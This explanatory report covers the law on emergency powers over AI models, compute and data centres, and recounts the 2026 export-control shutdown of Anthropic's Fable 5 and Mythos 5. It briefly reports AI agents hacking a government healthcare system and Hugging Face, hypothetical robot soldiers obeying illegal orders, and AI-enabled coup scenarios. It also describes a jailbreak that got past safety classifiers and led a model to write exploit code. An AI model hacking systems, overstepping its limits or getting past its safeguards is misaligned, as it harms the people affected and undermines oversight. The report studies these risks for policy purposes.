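# Safeguards on Emergency Powers over AI Infrastructure

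## What is an emergency power, and what would an AI emergency be?

An emergency power is authority beyond what ordinary law allows, which a government may use only in a crisis. Examples include curfews and decrees that take effect without a vote in parliament. In an AI emergency, a government could order an AI model to be switched off, take over the data centres that run it, or send drones and robots to keep order in a city. Any of these might be the right response to a real danger, but they would also quickly give a few people a lot of control. The difficulty is granting that control in a way that allows somebody else to end it.

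Nearly every state has emergency powers. The International Law Association, a society of international lawyers, reported in 2025 that 166 of the 180 constitutions in one database contained an emergency provision as of 2021. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from an intergovernmental body that advises on constitution-writing, explains that such provisions can allow a government to suspend some rights, concentrate decisions in the central executive and even delay elections. The usual justification is speed. Legislatures are deliberately slow, and the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, describes emergency powers as a temporary increase in executive power for crises that move too fast for Congress.

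An emergency is hard to plan for as well as urgent. *National Emergency Powers* (2021), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, quotes the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin, who described an emergency as a condition too unstable or too rare for officials to handle "according to rule". The report excludes natural disasters for this reason, since long-standing relief programmes now deal with them without disturbing the constitution. Some AI crises may also become routine enough for ordinary law. If cloud outages keep recurring, for example, a legislature can write an ordinary statute to deal with them. For an event that nobody has seen before, it has little choice but to grant a broad power and set limits on its use.

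### Declared emergencies and standing powers

Under American law, a president can use some powers only after declaring an emergency. The Brennan Center has counted 137 statutory powers that a presidential declaration can make available, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the president to declare the emergency formally and name the statutes being invoked, and it gives Congress a way to overrule the president.

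A recent emergency declaration affects the electricity supply that AI depends on. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an order of 26 August, rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign parties once he has declared an emergency. According to Mondaq's *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order Addressing Risks Of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment*, the order allows the Secretary of Energy to ban purchases of certain foreign-made grid equipment and to set conditions on equipment already in use. Those conditions can include disconnection or removal, according to The Tribune's *Trump signs executive order banning foreign equipment from US grid*, and the administration cited AI and data centres among the reasons the grid matters. President Trump had signed a similar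 order in his first term, which President Biden paused and then rescinded in 2021, so a declared emergency can end when the presidency changes hands and later be declared again.

The other route needs no declaration. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president set priorities for the manufacture of military material. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported Trump's view that this act and existing national security laws already give the government enough power to rein in AI threats. Experts cautioned that nobody had tested such tools against frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The act was due to expire in December 2026, but that date applies to the whole statute and does not separately limit each order a president makes under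 it.

The distinction between powers that require a declared emergency and standing powers matters for safeguards. If the reporting duties and time limit depend on a declaration, a president who uses a standing power in a hurry avoids them. The International Law Association calls crisis measures taken without a declaration "de facto" emergencies, and argues that courts should judge them at least as strictly as declared ones. That may be sound law, but an undeclared emergency has no official start date, and so no obvious date on which anyone must review whether it is over.

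Calling something an emergency has no legal effect by itself. On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency" (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*) and demanded immediate action from Congress. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that the speech changed no law, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act and no vote followed. One senator also cannot make the declaration by Congress that the 13 additional powers require. In any case, Sanders wanted ordinary legislation, a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence that had been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September.

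### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can govern who declares an emergency, what the government may do during it, how long it lasts, or who reviews it.

Most constitutions let the executive declare a state of emergency, often with a deadline by which the legislature must review the decision. They differ much more on how serious the situation must be. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights lets a state suspend rights only during a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Myanmar's constitution, one of the vaguer ones that the International Law Association cites, requires only a situation that endangers the public's lives, shelter or property.

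Even a strict threshold leaves open who decides whether the facts meet it. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes a single week in November 2026 when Microsoft's email failed around the world, a network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, JPMorgan Chase's transactions stalled, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went offline. Trump said "It's fine", and the Director of National Intelligence said that there had been no cyberattack. Outside experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) were less sure. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures, but would not rule it out. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suspected that AI had contributed indirectly, by finding so many software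 flaws so fast that companies rushed out repairs all at once. A president inclined to declare an emergency could have used that week to justify it, though Trump saw no reason to. No wording of the threshold would have settled the matter, because the disagreement was about what had caused the outages.

The law can limit a government's emergency powers by listing the permitted measures, or by barring any suspension of certain rights and requiring that all other measures be necessary and proportionate to the danger. On paper, the US Constitution allows only one of its provisions to be suspended in an emergency: habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention.

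Limits on duration are usually sunset clauses, which end a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it. The constitutions of Brazil, Ecuador, France and Egypt all contain one.

Legislatures and courts are responsible for reviewing emergency powers, but their review tends to weaken during an emergency, when it is needed. In France, nobody referred the emergency health law of March 2020 to the Constitutional Council before it took effect, and constitutional challenges to the law were decided only months later. The International Law Association notes that courts may also defer to the executive to avoid slowing its response. In some emergencies, governments have replaced the judges.

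### What there is to seize or switch off

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Running the model takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model, even without the company that made it.

A government can target an AI model or the data centre that runs it. A shutdown order restricts, suspends or switches off either one, while a takeover keeps the machines running under new management. The US government used powers of this kind against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026. After a takeover, the owner can get back the computing hardware, which is bulky and easy to find, but the model's weights (its learned parameters) can be copied onto storage devices, and a copy works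 exactly as well as the original.

### Four kinds of AI crisis

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot promptly stop it. In his December speech, Sanders said Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent, a program that takes actions by itself, had hacked into the country's healthcare system. He called it the first known breach of a sovereign government by a rogue AI. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reported this as the senator's account, which is weaker evidence than a technical investigation, though agents from the same company had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In such a crisis, the natural request is to switch the system off quickly.

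In an attack carried out with AI, the system does what a malicious user wants. Sanders quoted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that November 2026 had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. The comparison came without totals or a definition of "AI-assisted", so it supports a trend better than it supports any particular measure. During such an attack, a government might want to cut off the attacker's access while keeping the best models running for its own defenders.

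The third kind of crisis, a failure or shortage of compute and power, can happen without a hostile actor. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* lists a fault on 15 November 2026 in Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia that affected 11 services, and elevated errors in Anthropic's models the next day. Amazon fixed its fault, but a longer failure in a country whose hospitals and banks relied on these services would raise the question of who gets the remaining capacity. The emergency power needed would be rationing, and a shutdown order would make the shortage worse.

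An AI emergency could also be unrest or war in which the state uses autonomous security forces, meaning drones, robots and software that carry out military or police tasks with little or no human decision at each step. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, describes a hypothetical country that hurriedly buys robot soldiers because a rival threatens it. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

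These cases need different and sometimes opposite responses. A single general power "over AI" would have to cover turning systems off, keeping them on, sharing them out and restraining the government's own AI systems. A power that wide is hard to limit by listing what it permits.

### How a temporary power becomes lasting control

The simplest way for a government to prolong an emergency is to renew it each time it expires. Ireland was officially in a state of emergency for almost 56 years, until 1995, and Algeria for 19. An emergency's purpose can also change. The Philippine government declared an emergency in 2016 after a terrorist attack in Mindanao, then used it to justify measures in its war on drugs. By 2020, the UN human rights chief had observed that the state of emergency appeared to have become normal. An emergency declared over one rogue AI agent could likewise end up covering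 unrelated AI systems.

Absorption into ordinary law is harder to notice. The declaration lapses on schedule, but by then the legislature has written the powers into a permanent statute. A UN special rapporteur whom the International Law Association cites regards this as creating a de facto emergency, with insidious long-term effects on human rights. Yet something similar happened with disaster relief, where ordinary law took over and everyone was better off. The difference is whether the permanent law keeps the limits along with the powers. If a government obtains access to a company's model weights for 30 days and later makes the same access a standing condition of doing business, the time limit is gone and legislators no longer have a renewal to vote down.

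Some emergency measures have effects that last whatever the law says afterwards. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln blockaded the southern ports and enlarged the army before Congress had met. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress or the courts might have rejected these steps in law, but he had already taken them in fact. Congress then approved the larger army. After the failed coup of 2016, the Turkish authorities closed more than 2,000 associations, universities, schools and other bodies and confiscated their assets. A court can later rule such a closure unlawful, but by then the staff have dispersed. AI makes such measures even harder to reverse. If a court annuls the seizure of a model a year later, it can order the government to delete its copies of the weights, but must rely on the government's word that it has done so. If a ministry or an army has meanwhile replaced people with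 software, it no longer has the people who knew how to do the work and could have refused to do it.

### Why control of AI is a special case

Every safeguard described so far assumes that the bodies meant to end the emergency will be about as strong at its end as at its start. Forethought gives a reason to doubt this. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on officials and workers to keep the state running, and these people can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that dependence and make strikes and civil disobedience much less effective. Sole access to very capable AI would also help a leader with, for instance, propaganda, surveillance, or finding weak points in the constitution's safeguards.

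The Forethought scenarios do not require an emergency, but an emergency could give a government the exclusive access they depend on. A government that takes over the leading model, or suspends it for everyone except itself, gains that access lawfully and perhaps for an excellent reason. The legislature must then decide whether the danger has passed, but it would be relying on information from the executive and arguing against an executive with far better analytical tools.

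Forethought's forecast rests on argument and invented scenarios. Forethought says the risks depend on AI far more advanced than what existed in April 2025, and that experts disagree about when or whether such systems will arrive. Its list of likely plotters includes leaders of AI companies as well as heads of state and military officials. A state with no emergency power over AI would have no quick way to stop a company executive who misused a model, so refusing the power altogether is not obviously the safe choice.

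Emergency powers over an AI system differ in who can use the system afterward. An order that switches it off for everyone leaves nobody able to use it, while a takeover moves the capability from a company to the government. An order that switches it off for everyone except the government is nominally a shutdown, but it affects the balance between the executive and the bodies that check it in the same way a takeover does.

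## Which existing laws let a government take control of compute or AI companies in a crisis?

No American statute gives the president a general power to take over an AI company, but several older laws each cover part of its business, such as its foreign customers, chip supply or electricity. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveyed those laws for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. It broadly concluded that the government could not license frontier models and the hardware behind them without new legislation. An emergency order needs less legal support than a permanent licensing system, since it may only have to hold for a few weeks. Some of the rules have also changed since the survey was published in July 2024.

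### The gateway: the National Emergencies Act

The National Emergencies Act does not by itself give a president power over companies. To declare an emergency, the president must name the statutes he wants to use, publish the declaration in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette), and keep a record of the rules issued under it. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. The act does not define an emergency, so any test of what counts as one has to come from the statute he names.

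Presidents who declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 nearly always invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the 1976 act by 2021, according to a Brennan Center count that Bullock and colleagues cite. A declaration can also let the president use section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 to close or seize communications equipment, which might include servers.

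### Foreign transactions: IEEPA

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. To use its powers, the president must declare an emergency over that particular threat. A foreign intelligence service stealing model weights would probably qualify, but an American model that escaped control in an American data centre might not.

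After making the declaration, the president may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could therefore stop a foreign buyer from renting cloud capacity or buying chips. Bullock and colleagues suggest that he could also attach conditions, such as requiring American developers to pass a safety evaluation before they sell subscriptions abroad. But the power does not cover a service that an American company sells to American customers with no foreign interest involved. Courts considered how broadly to read "regulate" in the litigation over President Trump's tariffs.

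In January 2024, the Biden administration's Commerce Department used IEEPA to propose a rule on cloud computing. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any transaction that could let one of them train an advanced model usable in cyberattacks. The administration relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign hackers in April 2015 instead of declaring a new one. A president can therefore use a long-renewed emergency for purposes not foreseen when it was declared. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but a president could still use IEEPA this way.

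An exemption in IEEPA bars the president from using it to block the import or export of "information or informational materials". The U.S. Code gives examples such as publications, films, compact disks and news feeds, and the exemption applies regardless of format or means of transmission. Whether model weights qualify is an open question. They are a file that one person can send to another, like the contents of a CD-ROM. But people can't read them, and Bullock and colleagues, discussing free speech, describe weights as purely functional because they tell a computer what to do.

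The exemption has an exception for material that the government already controls under certain export provisions. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, describes these as controls to support nonproliferation or combat terrorism. A government that had restricted a model's weights on those grounds could argue that the exemption no longer protected them. A developer could dispute this because the exception cites an export statute that Congress has since replaced.

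The Treasury once held that the exemption did not protect materials unfinished on the date of the transaction, and Congress widened the exemption in 1994 in response. A government that wanted to cut off foreign users of an AI service might try that argument again, because the model writes its answers after the customer has paid.

### Does the bulk-power emergency of August 2026 cover data centres?

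The bulk-power emergency that Trump declared on 26 August 2026 is an example of IEEPA in use. The order mentions data centres and AI only as a reason for protecting the grid. Its rules concern equipment for the bulk-power system, meaning high-voltage transmission and the power stations that keep the grid reliable.

The Secretary of Energy can ban a purchase only after finding that it poses a serious risk, such as sabotage or a cut in supply. The Secretary must also find that the equipment, its software or its maintenance comes from a supplier under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity", such as a country under an American arms embargo. Before ordering a utility to disconnect or remove installed equipment, the Secretary must consider reliability, the availability of replacements and the continuity of essential services.

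None of this gives the government control of a data centre. The order covers transmission lines of 69 kilovolts or more, but not local distribution. Its equipment list does not include chips, servers or model weights, and the order does not cover most unlisted items.

It is less clear whether the order covers data centres' own power equipment. The list includes backup generators, battery storage and uninterruptible power supplies "supporting critical infrastructure", all of which large data centres own. But the definition applies to items used in the grid's substations, control rooms and generating stations, so a generator at an ordinary data centre is probably not covered. A data centre with its own power station might be in a different position. The order could also affect data centres indirectly. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power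 System* (2026), upgrades to high-voltage lines that serve large customers may fall under the order even though local distribution does not. If the Secretary ordered a utility to disconnect a foreign-made transformer, a data centre supplied through it could lose power.

The Department of Energy had not settled the scope when it asked on 9 September for comments by 9 October. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) predicted closer scrutiny of large AI projects that use covered equipment. The order gave the department 120 days, until 24 December, to publish any necessary rules. It also requires regular reports to Congress.

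### Priority orders: the Defense Production Act

To issue an order under the Defense Production Act, the president, or an agency acting for him, must judge that it will promote the "national defense". Congress has widened that term several times, and it now includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The threat does not have to be foreign, and responding to a large AI-assisted cyberattack would easily qualify.

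The main tool is the priority order. A federal agency attaches one of two ratings to a contract, "DO" or "DX". The supplier must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before any unrated work. A ministry dealing with a cyberattack could therefore go ahead of private customers in the queue for chips or cloud capacity. The regulations let a company decline an order for something it does not supply. Bullock and colleagues note that a president could override this by executive order, because the limit is in the regulations and not in the act. James Baker, a legal scholar they cite, thought it unclear whether the act lets a government compel companies to provide things they do not ordinarily provide.

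The act also allows the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which on paper is a much wider power. A government could reserve scarce chips for companies that met its safety conditions, or order the others to set aside their frontier models and do different work. The government left the allocation power unused for decades after the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to speed up production of masks and ventilators, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency also used the allocation power, issuing a temporary rule that reserved scarce respirators, masks and gloves for domestic use and restricted their export. Critics of the Biden order on AI argued that the act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing because they saw safety testing as part of making a product, but no court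 had ruled on the point.

The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government requisition property. The 1950 act did, in a part called "Authority to Requisition", but that part lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to Congressional Research Service (2024) testimony to Congress. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the remaining powers fall under three titles, none of which covers requisition. The government can therefore use the act to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, but not to take ownership of a company. A priority order for computing time would not give the government the data center, and it would be a weak basis for demanding a copy of a model's weights.

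A third power, in section 705, lets the government demand information even when there is no emergency. Biden's October 2023 order used it to make developers report on their training runs, who held their models' weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. Developers did not have to hand over the weights themselves. This use of section 705 was unusual because the reports were to continue indefinitely, while earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time.

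The act does not let the government conscript a company's engineers. Agencies can hire outside the normal civil service rules and train a reserve of executives, but only from people who are willing. If the president approves a voluntary agreement between competitors, section 708 gives them a defence against antitrust claims. This defence could cover a joint pause in training, which might be the quickest way to slow several developers at once if they all agree.

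Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. In December 2025 Congress extended those provisions by only eight months, to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

### Export controls

Export control law is the fastest of these tools, and the government can use it without an emergency. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, in some cases only to certain countries. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular activity. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, which received such a letter on 26 August 2022, with no public consultation, covering certain chips for China and Russia.

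Showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an "export", so an order covering a model's weights could affect which of the company's own employees may work on it. Separate rules prohibit Americans from giving almost any kind of "support" to certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, which could in principle include access to a model.

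Export controls are weakest against models whose weights are already public, because they generally don't cover software that its owner has published without restriction. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption code. A developer that keeps its weights private has much less protection. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion put the weights of the most capable private models on the control list for the first time, but the next administration abandoned the rule that May. On paper, export law leaves a company free to run its model for American users at home. But an export order may still force the company to switch the model off for everyone if it cannot separate foreign users and staff from American ones.

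### Emergency orders over electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the emergency power that the government has used on data centres. The Secretary of Energy can invoke it without notice or a hearing in response to a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or equipment, or "other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the power as discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. An order that conflicts with environmental rules lasts at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it repeatedly. The statute sets no fixed time limit on other orders.

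In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would use this power to bring customers' backup generators into service. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page records the resulting order, issued on 26 January to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. More orders followed in May, during the summer heatwaves and in October.

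The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), for example, allowed PJM to direct data centres and other large customers to run their own generators instead of using grid power from 3 to 7 July. PJM could do this only as a last resort, before or while cutting off other customers. Hospitals, emergency services, defence sites and similar facilities were exempt. PJM had to tell the department within a day which generators it had called on. Under an earlier version of the order, PJM had come close to using this authority on the evening of 2 July. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much backup generation had run under any of these orders.

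These orders require a data centre to use a different source of power, so its computers stay on. None of the uses that the Congressional Research Service describes involved cutting off a customer. The wording of section 202(c) is broad enough that a Secretary might try to use it to switch off an AI system, but a federal appeals court narrowed its scope in September 2026, in a case about a Michigan coal plant that the department had kept open past its retirement date. The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* reports that the court called the power "a narrow, last-resort backstop". An emergency must be a risk to the grid's reliability that needs an immediate federal response, not just a possible shortage, and the department must find that the state responsible will not act in time.

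A danger can still qualify before it arrives. The court gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that would fail in three years unless somebody acted now. By that standard, an AI system attacking the grid's controls might justify an order, but one stealing money or designing a weapon would not. The ruling matters because the department had come to rely heavily on section 202(c), issuing 61 orders in about two years, compared with 21 between 1977 and 2024.

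Federal authority over large electricity customers is also limited. On 9 October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity, rejected a plan from the grid operator PJM that would have let new data centres connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to have their power cut ahead of grid emergencies. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, the commission found that the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates. It did approve a register of customers that use 50 megawatts or more. The register doesn't cut anyone's power, but a government would start with one if it needed to find the largest data centres quickly.

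### Texas and its large customers

Texas claimed the power that PJM failed to get when it passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025. The law applies to customers that use 75 megawatts or more, including most of the largest AI data centres. Customers of this size that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator is already cutting off other customers. In an emergency, the operator can also tell large customers with enough backup generation to either run it or reduce their demand.

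The trigger is a shortage of electricity, so the law doesn't directly address a dangerous model. Cutting the supply to a building would also stop every program in it once the backup power ran out, and wouldn't affect copies of the model in other states. But once a utility can disconnect a data centre remotely, a later legislature could add a new trigger without requiring new equipment.

The Texas governor's August 2026 pause on grid approvals for data centres can delay new facilities, but it gives the state no control over the computers in facilities that are already running.

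### Britain and the European Union

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives the British government a broad power, subject to short deadlines, to make emergency regulations. The monarch makes them in council, or a senior minister does if there is no time for that. The regulations must pass what officials call the triple test: an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security; new powers are urgently necessary because existing law is inadequate or too slow; and the measures are proportionate. The act's definition of damage to human welfare includes disruption to money, energy, communications and health services, so a severe AI-assisted attack or cloud failure could meet it.

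The regulations can do almost anything that an act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning or confiscating property with or without compensation. A British minister could therefore take over a data centre and the weights stored in it, which goes further than any of the American powers above. The regulations would have little effect on a model that runs abroad, however. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can then make new ones. They cannot ban strikes, impose military service or amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can strike them down. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government chose to pass a new statute instead of using Part 2.

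The EU's power covers less but has looser limits on when it can be used. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may start with a "structured dialogue" and can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

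The Commission can use Article 93 without a declaration of emergency, and the article sets no end date for a restriction. The Commission cannot seize the weights or run the model, and a withdrawal from the European market would leave the model available elsewhere. These limits make abuse less dangerous than under a power of seizure. They also make the article slow for a crisis that unfolds in hours, because the only penalty for refusing is a fine imposed later.

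### The powers compared

| Law | Trigger and decision-maker | What it can reach | Time limit | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (US) | President declares an emergency; no statutory definition | Nothing directly; unlocks other statutes | One year, renewable | Congress |
| IEEPA (US) | President declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat | Foreign deals in chips, cloud access and AI services; weights uncertain | Same as the declaration | Congress and courts |
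| Bulk-power order of August 2026 (US) | Energy Secretary finds a foreign link and a serious risk | Foreign-made grid equipment; data centres only indirectly | Same as the declaration | Congress and courts |
| Defense Production Act (US) | President or agency judges that an order promotes national defence | Priority for chips and cloud capacity; company information; no seizure | None for each order; most of the act is temporary | Congress at renewal; courts |
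| Export controls (US) | Commerce Department lists an item or sends a letter | Chips, private weights, foreign users and staff | None | Courts, including on free speech |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) (US) | Energy Secretary finds an emergency on the grid | Power plants and data centres' backup generators | 90 days if it conflicts with environmental rules, renewable; otherwise none | Courts |
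| Senate Bill 6 (Texas) | Grid operator faces a power shortage | Electricity for new customers of 75 megawatts or more | Length of the shortage | State utility commission |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | Ministers find that the triple test is met | Almost anything within the UK, including data centres and weights | Seven days without Parliament's approval; 30 days at most, though ministers can make new regulations | Parliament and courts |
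| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | European Commission finds a breach or serious risk | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | None | EU courts |

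## What happened when the US government used such powers against an AI company in 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models, and within hours the company had switched both off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the department's action the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The controls lasted 18 days. They rested on a standing power, so President Trump did not have to declare an emergency.

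### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Because both shared the same underlying model, a user who found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, might get some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

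Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

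Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company would need a licence "until further notice" before it gave any foreign national access to either model, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

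The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Allied governments also lost a tool that many had been using to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who was running for president, wrote that a country dependent on other people's technology could be "unplugged overnight".

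### How the government eased and lifted the order

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, with an annex listing organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so nobody had to check each person's nationality. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, wrote that they included government agencies and major companies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

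For the next four days, the government decided which organisations could use what Anthropic called the most effective model in the world for finding and exploiting software flaws. There were good reasons to give the operators of power grids and banks access first, but a government could use a similar list of approved organisations to reward its friends.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to restore access for its other domestic and foreign partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

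Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of blocking more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised to:

- give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before release;
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
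- assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave no end date for these commitments. According to a Reuters report on the letter lifting the controls (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The 18-day order thus left Anthropic with obligations that could last for years, though the company presented many of them as an extension of its existing work with the government.

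### How strong was the security case?

iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's June letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not give Anthropic specific evidence of this risk. The company said the same day that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

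The officials' fear was reasonable, because by Anthropic's account Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also said that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. If officials believed Amazon had found the start of such a method, each extra day of public access gave hostile users time to find it too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

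Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It reported that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. Those eight included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, this jailbreak would have given a Chinese intelligence service nothing that it could not get from a Chinese model.

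Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Its statement on 12 June described the findings as minor vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code that the company acknowledged on 30 June. But outsiders shared its view. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

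The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. An Anthropic source told Axios that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, spoke to officials after they had told the company that the controls were coming. That account is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of the order as a last resort. The public evidence shows that the general danger was real, but it only weakly supports the claim that this jailbreak justified a worldwide shutdown. The government may have had classified evidence that would change that assessment.

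### Is using a model an "export"?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, the same kind of notice that Nvidia received about its chips in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly uses such letters to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. The department does not publish the letters. This one was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

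Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using a country-specific rule to require licences for every foreign person.

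A more basic problem is that a customer who uses Fable 5 from Toronto never receives the model. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and only the question and the answer cross the border. The order can be lawful as applied to that customer only if giving access to the model counts as exporting it.

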